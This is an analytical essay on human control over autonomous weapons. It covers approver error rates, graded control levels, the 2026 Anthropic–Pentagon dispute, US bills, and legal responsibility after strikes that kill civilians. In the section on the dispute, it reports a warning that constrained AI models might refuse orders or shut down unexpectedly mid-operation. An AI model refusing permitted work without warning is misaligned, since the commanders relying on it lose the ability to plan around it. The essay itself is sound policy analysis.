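| Plan | Civilian vehicles met | No approver | Approver stops 10% | Approver stops 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
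| One four-hour search of the whole road | 40 | 33% | 30% | 11% |
| Four one-hour searches away from the village | 16 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| A single one-hour search away from the village | 4 | 4% | 4% | 1% |

If only the risk to civilians counts, tighter limits look better than approval. An approver would have to stop about 90 per cent of wrongful strikes to make the long search as safe as the single short one. But the short search has only a 25 per cent chance of finding the tanks, whereas a drone with an approver can search for the full four hours. Approvers sometimes refuse real targets. If they refused one tank in five, a drone that otherwise attacked every tank it found would hit an average of 2.4 of the three tanks in the long search, compared with 0.75 in the single short search without an approver.

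The best plan in the table combines the two standards. Four short searches with a good approver cover the whole period in which the tanks might come, at a risk of about 5 per cent. So a commander with a reliable link and a capable approver has little reason to choose only one standard.

Whether the approver is capable depends largely on what they know about the drone. Suppose that four in five of its wrongful strikes would be on excavators. An approver who knows this looks for digging arms and stops 85 per cent of the strikes on excavators but only 10 per cent of the others, which is 70 per cent overall (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 10). An approver who doesn't know it stops 10 per cent of both kinds. In this example, knowing one fact from the test report reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 11 per cent.

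How much approval helps also depends on what the approver sees. If a drone mistakes excavators for tanks because the two look alike in infrared, an approver who sees only the infrared image will probably make the same mistake.

An outsider could also use these rates to examine a log of approvals. In 100 of the long searches, the drone would propose about 40 civilian vehicles and, if the tanks always came, 300 tanks. An approver who stops 70 per cent of wrongful strikes would refuse about 28 of the civilian vehicles, and one who stops 10 per cent would refuse about four. A log with almost no refusals is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove carelessness, because the drone may have performed better than in its trials. A more reliable check is to mix recorded false targets into exercises, without telling the approvers which they are, and count how many they stop.

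### Varying the level of approval

Amoroso and Tamburrini offer the most developed scheme that includes both standards. In their view, human control must stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. They argue that no single arrangement achieves this for every weapon, so the required level of control should vary. They adapt a five-level scale from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey.

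| Level | Division of labour | Where their model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets that people planned in advance, or in places such as the high seas and deserts once a person confirms that no civilians are there |
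| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | By agreed exception, for the defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with Phalanx |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

The exceptions are if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the required level of control. States would have to agree on each exception internationally, and anything they had not agreed on would stay at level 1 or 2. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour are reasons to require those higher levels of control because they make a weapon less predictable.

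The default is thus stricter than ordinary per-engagement approval, which is level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not let the road drone propose one tank at a time for approval, because it searches for targets of opportunity among civilians. A person would have to choose the target, at least from a set of suggestions. Choosing presumably makes people think more than approving does, since they have to compare. The difference may be small, though, if the software ranks its suggestions and the operator always picks the top one.

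Training and design requirements apply at every level. The treaty Amoroso and Tamburrini propose has separate sections on training, control by design and control in use. Military personnel would have to learn where the weapon's autonomous functions are known or likely to fail, and how hard its behaviour is to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini still regard the last interaction before the weapon fires as the core of the problem. They reject the Dutch government's position that planning an attack can be enough control by itself, because circumstances may change after launch.

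Combining the two standards is better than using either alone. A 20-second screening might satisfy the rule for level 2 or 3, but it would fail the requirement that operators understand what they are approving. The combined scheme still has weaknesses.

The most serious problem with this default is probably that every exception needs international agreement. The automatic mode of Phalanx would be unlawful until states agreed to allow it, and if they negotiated by consensus, one hostile government could delay the exception for years. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the burden to fall on those who propose less control, which is sensible, but the states that own such weapons would have little reason to join. A treaty could reduce the problem by including an initial list of exceptions.

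The scheme also seems too strict about explanations. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that a weapon is incompatible with meaningful human control if it cannot give understandable reasons for its proposals, with a possible exception for very fast defences. They acknowledge that deep neural networks mostly could not do this in 2019. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid a drone whose neural network only points out vehicles, even if an operator then studies the video for two minutes and makes the choice. That operator mainly needs to know when the network tends to be wrong.

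The ban on level 5 can also produce odd results. A ten-minute search for warships over an empty stretch of ocean, with no communications link, would be unlawful, but if states had agreed to the exception, an operator could lawfully confirm a planned strike in a crowded city at level 3, perhaps after an inadequate look at a poor picture. The model's other requirements are supposed to prevent such an inadequate look, but outsiders find those requirements the hardest to check.

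### A contract that excludes autonomous weapons

While the Geneva talks continued, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, tried to require a human role by contract. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024. The department wanted permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

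According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. This is closer to an objection about performance than to a principle that a person must always decide, and it would lose its force if the models became reliable enough. As of April, nobody had publicly reported that the Pentagon was using such a model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about permission for possible future use.

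On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of military contracts. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil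 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

The government's position is that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. This is a serious argument because voters cannot remove a company's management. The appeals court's majority also took up Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. A standard based on commanders' understanding gives this worry some support, since a commander who does not know when the software will refuse an order cannot plan around it. But the worry is about unexpected refusals, and if a contract openly excludes one use,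 the commander can know in advance not to rely on the model for it.

Contracts are a weak way to secure human control. Anthropic's terms could bind only its own products, and in July 2025 the department had made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. A supplier may also not know how the military uses its software. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute reportedly grew out of Anthropic asking how its software had been used. Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons would not have required approval of every strike. Under the definitions the service gives, a "fully" autonomous weapon has no human supervision, so the exclusion might not have covered a weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches.

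The department's own phrase, "all lawful purposes", settles even less, because the United States holds that the law of war does not require human control. A promise to stay within the law therefore does not by itself guarantee that a person is involved at any point.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter for every supplier at once, but so far it has mainly required information. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it. A later law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements let legislators see some of a process that the public cannot see, but they do not limit what the department may approve.

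The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 went further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would put the directive's review procedure into statute and require that people can supervise a weapon, receive adequate data from it, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. These conditions would allow supervision without requiring a person to approve each attack, and in the same draft the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. A munition without a communications link would have difficulty meeting the conditions, so the draft might restrict long-range weapons more than the directive does.

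The draft's one absolute rule would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A rule without exceptions suits nuclear launch because a mistake could be catastrophic and such decisions are so rare that the usual complaint about workload does not apply. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee did not include this.

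The committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps remaining in the protection of civilians.

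A compromise version of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its parts on procurement and research include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, but no section heading in those parts mentions human judgement. Defence bills also deal with such subjects in their general provisions, so anyone who has to comply should check the enacted text for the June framework. If it is not there, Directive 3000.09 remains the main basis for the human role in American autonomous weapons.

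## Establishing responsibility after unlawful harm

After a strike kills civilians, an investigator has to establish whether the people behind it met the understanding standard and whether anyone broke the law. These are separate questions, because a captain who skipped a course may have broken an army rule without committing a war crime, and a fully trained officer can still commit one.

### Five questions and the records that answer them

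| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the army use the weapon within its tested conditions? | Test reports, the legal review and its conditions, the mission order, weather and traffic reports for the hour of the strike |
| 2. Did its users hold certificates for that software version? | The version installed on the weapon, the certificates, the exam answers behind them |
| 3. What did they expect it to do? | Planning sheets, risk estimates, messages and legal advice, all from before the launch |
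| 4. What did it do? | The weapon's log, stored or transmitted images, wreckage, satellite pictures, witnesses |
| 5. Who could have stopped it? | Records of the communications link, the duty roster, the orders for lost contact, what the screen showed and for how long |

Taking the questions in this order protects against hindsight. Once investigators have seen photographs of a burnt-out bus, almost any risk looks obvious, so they should answer the first three questions in writing, using documents that predate the launch, before they study the strike itself.

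Investigators first need to preserve the records. They should copy the software from another munition in the same batch before the next update overwrites it. They should also compare the weapon's clock with the one at headquarters, since a 30-second difference can change the finding on whether a recall order came in time. A log entry such as "tank, 0.91" records only what the software calculated. It doesn't prove that there was a tank or that anybody read the entry.

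Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when the enemy jams a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. The images may be destroyed with the drone, but the target profile, the search area, the time limit and a copy of the software remain on the ground and help answer most of the five questions. Investigators can also run the same software on pictures of similar places and count its mistakes. This can show whether such a mistake was likely, though not what happened on the day.

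Outside investigators have more difficulty getting access to evidence. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems required states to have effective "internal" mechanisms for investigating incidents, which leaves each army to investigate itself. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September that the final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An army may need both the code and the data to investigate a weapon it bought abroad.

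### State responsibility

Holding the state responsible is usually the simplest route, because nobody has to prove what a particular officer was thinking. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the general rules in 2001. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, as conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this article is a better basis than Article 8, which covers people who act under a state's direction or control. A government might answer a claim under Article 8 by saying that nobody was controlling the weapon when it fired, but Article 4 applies whether a soldier or a computer carried out the last step.

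In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2021 paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, Boutin points out that a state can also break the law before any strike, by failing to verify that the technology it buys can comply with the state's obligations. This failure is a violation even if the weapon never harms anyone.

But a state is responsible for a strike attributed to it only if the strike also breached a rule. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, and most precautions are required only as far as they are feasible. If an army tested a munition well and trained its people, but the munition failed in a way nobody could foresee, the state may have broken no rule.

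Victims of a breach may have nowhere to bring a claim, because IHL has no binding forum, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes. They often depend on goodwill. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, but it did not accept legal liability.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

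Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, a person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur" in the ordinary course of events, unless the statute provides otherwise.

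This is hard to prove for an autonomous weapon. A commander who ordered the four-hour search of the road in the earlier example accepted a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike. Knowing of that serious risk is different from being aware that a civilian vehicle would be hit.

Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, would describe this commander better, but courts differ on whether it is enough to convict. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its gravest breaches, and in the Galić case the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness but not negligence. Boutin cites the legal scholar Marta Bo, who relies on that reading to argue for convicting operators who foresee and accept the risk that civilians will be attacked. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 more strictly, so the ICC might acquit a commander whom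 a court applying the Protocol's definition would convict.

The requirement of knowledge also, perversely, makes an officer who has read the test report and knows about the 33 per cent risk easier to convict than one who never opened it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes a related problem, which is that a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the weapon did because time passes between the decision and the attack. A written prediction from before the launch makes that defence much harder to sustain.

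Intent is sometimes easier to establish than one might expect given the technology. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but the drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim.

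A prosecutor could start with the order. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. If this one had no military use and the operators knew it, they directed an attack at a civilian object, whatever the software did next. The deaths are harder to classify because they followed from a navigation error, though anyone who attacks a petrol station can expect people to be nearby.

Statements about a weapon can also be evidence. In a 2024 strike near Bakhmut, ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the strike, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Nothing in the account suggests a crime, since the dead were combatants. But if a commander said the same about an area with civilians in it, a prosecutor would need little more evidence to prove knowledge.

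### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

Commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not commit or order. Under Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and who did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or refer them for investigation and prosecution.

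The knowledge requirement of command responsibility suits the understanding standard well. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that information counts if it was available to the superior, even if the superior never read it, so failing to read a weapon's test report would be a poor excuse for a commander.

Both articles are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because they require someone other than the commander to have done wrong first. A munition cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit a war crime, and a commander cannot refer it for prosecution. Some scholars whom Boutin cites would still apply the doctrine to superiors who fail to place proper limits on a weapon. That would stretch the doctrine a long way, and the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Treating a munition as one of the "forces" that commit crimes looks like such an analogy.

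Command responsibility applies as usual when a human subordinate misuses the weapon. If a crew knowingly sends munitions over a crowded market, and its commander had reports that the crew had done so before, the commander may be liable under either article. If the commander launches the munition personally, liability depends on the commander's own intent or knowledge rather than on command responsibility.

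### Miller's model

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, proposes defining meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. He reasons that commanders control an operation and answer for it, even though they do not control each pull of a trigger. A weapon's design must therefore allow them to understand its capabilities and limits and explain these to their forces, to restrict at least when and where it operates, and to investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

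This standard requires commanders to understand the weapon, and it usefully adds an investigation after a failure. Miller argues that if commanders cannot find out why a weapon failed, they will probably have to restrict its use sharply or stop using it. He adds that if a commander relied on a false assurance about reliability from a higher headquarters, the superior who gave it may be at fault rather than the commander, unless the commander should have known better.

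Miller accepts that a commander is not liable for a failure nobody could foresee, which he compares to a guidance error in a satellite-guided bomb. But he says this excuse works only once. He quotes Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, who says the test is "whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

A commander can plead surprise at an autonomous weapon's errors more than once. Suppose a drone mistakes an excavator for a tank, and a month later it does the same with a combine harvester. If investigators concluded after the first strike that the drone misreads heavy machinery in general, the second strike was foreseeable. If they recorded only that it misread an excavator, the commander can plead surprise again. Each software update may also introduce new errors that commanders can claim they did not foresee.

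The model's legal basis is also weaker than Miller suggests. He derives the duty to investigate partly from Article 87, which concerns breaches by people, but he would apply it to accidents that may not be breaches. Article 57 is a better basis because it requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a commander who launches the same munition again without investigating why it failed has hardly done so.

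### Does a duty to understand close the accountability gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers cannot fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour they could not foresee, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended this argument to autonomous weapons.

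A duty to understand the weapon closes part of the gap. It makes failing to read the test report a breach in itself, so an army can discipline an officer who never read it and says the strike came as a surprise, even if no prosecutor can prove intent. The duty also covers people who would rarely face a war crimes trial, such as a trainer who passed everyone or a programme manager who withheld a test result.

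But the duty also gives a good defence to anyone who fulfilled it. A commander with a valid certificate, an approved weapon and a sensible plan has met the standard, so if the weapon then fails unforeseeably, no individual is to blame. This is the right result for criminal law, because punishing people for accidents they could not prevent is unjust. It still leaves the victims with nothing, which is a reason to separate compensation from punishment.

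The standard can also shift blame down the chain of command. *Warfare* (2026) notes that people may unfairly blame the person who made the original decision for a machine's unpredictable actions. A certificate makes this easier, because an army can produce a signed statement that the operator understood the weapon. Boutin warns that operators can have very limited control over complex systems. She thinks prosecuting developers would probably be scapegoating too, except in cases of intentional wrongdoing.

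When an operator is accused of wrongly letting a strike go ahead, investigators can test the accusation by showing the same screen, for the same number of seconds, to 20 other certified operators who don't know the outcome. If 18 of them also let the strike go ahead, the fault probably lies in the display, the training or the time allowed.

### Who answers when a person approves each strike

When a person must approve each attack, the log includes the approver's name. This helps establish responsibility if the approver had a clear view, because someone who sees a bus full of passengers and authorises the strike has shown intent in a way that a distant commander rarely does. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, one delegation defends the concept of human control as necessary to determine who would be legally responsible.

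Being named in the approval log doesn't prove guilt, though. An approver who sees a blurred shape labelled "tank" lacks intent, as does the commander in the road example. The approver is also likely to be junior. The officer who allowed 20 seconds per target and the official who bought a drone with only an infrared camera may have contributed more to the mistake, but they won't be named in the log.

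Under the understanding standard, investigators look first at those people. They are harder to find, and there is a greater risk that everyone is slightly at fault and nobody is held responsible. An investigator working under an approval rule would still benefit from asking all five questions, since the approver's name answers only part of the fifth.

### Making states and companies pay

Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be held responsible for "war torts", serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons, because often no individual has the intent that a war crime requires. Strict liability would go further by making a state compensate for the harm its weapon caused even if nobody was at fault. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is a precedent, since it makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive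 debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

Boutin sees the appeal of strict liability for malfunctions, but notes that it would require a new treaty and thinks states should first enforce existing law. A treaty looks distant, since Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" at the November Review Conference, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

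Another objection is that strict liability for autonomous weapons alone might lead an army to use artillery instead, which could kill more civilians without making the state strictly liable. Applying the same rule to every weapon would avoid this, but states would be even less likely to accept it. Rich states might also treat compensation as an ordinary expense, which is a reason to keep criminal law as well, but families should still receive the money.

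Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants companies to be liable, and criticises the Geneva report for assigning them no liability. Boutin favours using domestic civil law to hold companies liable. In the United States, the Supreme Court has since 1988 protected suppliers from many claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. The disclosure condition is worth copying elsewhere, because it gives companies a reason to tell armies how their weapons fail.

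### A strike after a software update

Suppose that on 1 March the army installs version 4.3 of the software on its coastal munitions, to replace the version that sometimes attacked harbour radars. On 12 March a captain launches a munition with two ports excluded from its search area. It hits a ferry 15 kilometres offshore and kills 12 people. The investigator finds the following:

1. The tests of version 4.3 concentrated on harbours. In 60 simulated runs past ferries at sea, the munition attacked two. The test team reported this, but the notice to units mentioned only the improvement in harbours.
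2. The captain and the operator held certificates for version 4.2. Army rules required the captain to compare version numbers before launch, and the captain did not.
3. The planning sheet treats the ports as the main danger and does not mention ferries. For version 4.2, this was a sound prediction.
4. The log shows that the ferry's radar scored 0.83 as a match for an air-defence radar, just above the threshold of 0.80. Investigators play 600 recordings of ferry radars to each version. The old one attacks once and the new one 18 times. If the recordings are realistic, about 94 per cent of such strikes would not have happened without the update.
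5. The link worked and the operator had 25 seconds to abort. The screen showed a matching radar but no shipping lanes, and 18 of 20 other operators would have let the munition continue.

The state most likely broke the law, because its army knew about the ferries and passing on a test result was feasible. The government cannot easily defend itself by saying the report was in a different office, because both offices belong to it.

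The officer who wrote the notice faces the greatest risk of personal criminal liability. If they had read the result about ferries and left it out of the notice, they may have been reckless. But two attacks in 60 runs do not make a strike on a ferry certain, so a conviction at the ICC seems unlikely. A national court might convict the officer of negligent killing or a breach of duty.

The captain neither intended nor foresaw the strike and so probably committed no war crime. The army can still discipline the captain for skipping the version check. The result with the 20 operators is a strong argument against blaming the operator. Command responsibility applies only if one of the people involved committed a crime that a superior should have prevented.

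If the 60 runs had instead produced no attacks and the crew had qualified on version 4.3, perhaps nobody would be at fault, and the families would depend on strict liability or a voluntary payment for compensation. But if the army kept the munition in service without new limits and it sank another ferry a week later, the commanders who knew about the first sinking could hardly call the second unforeseeable.
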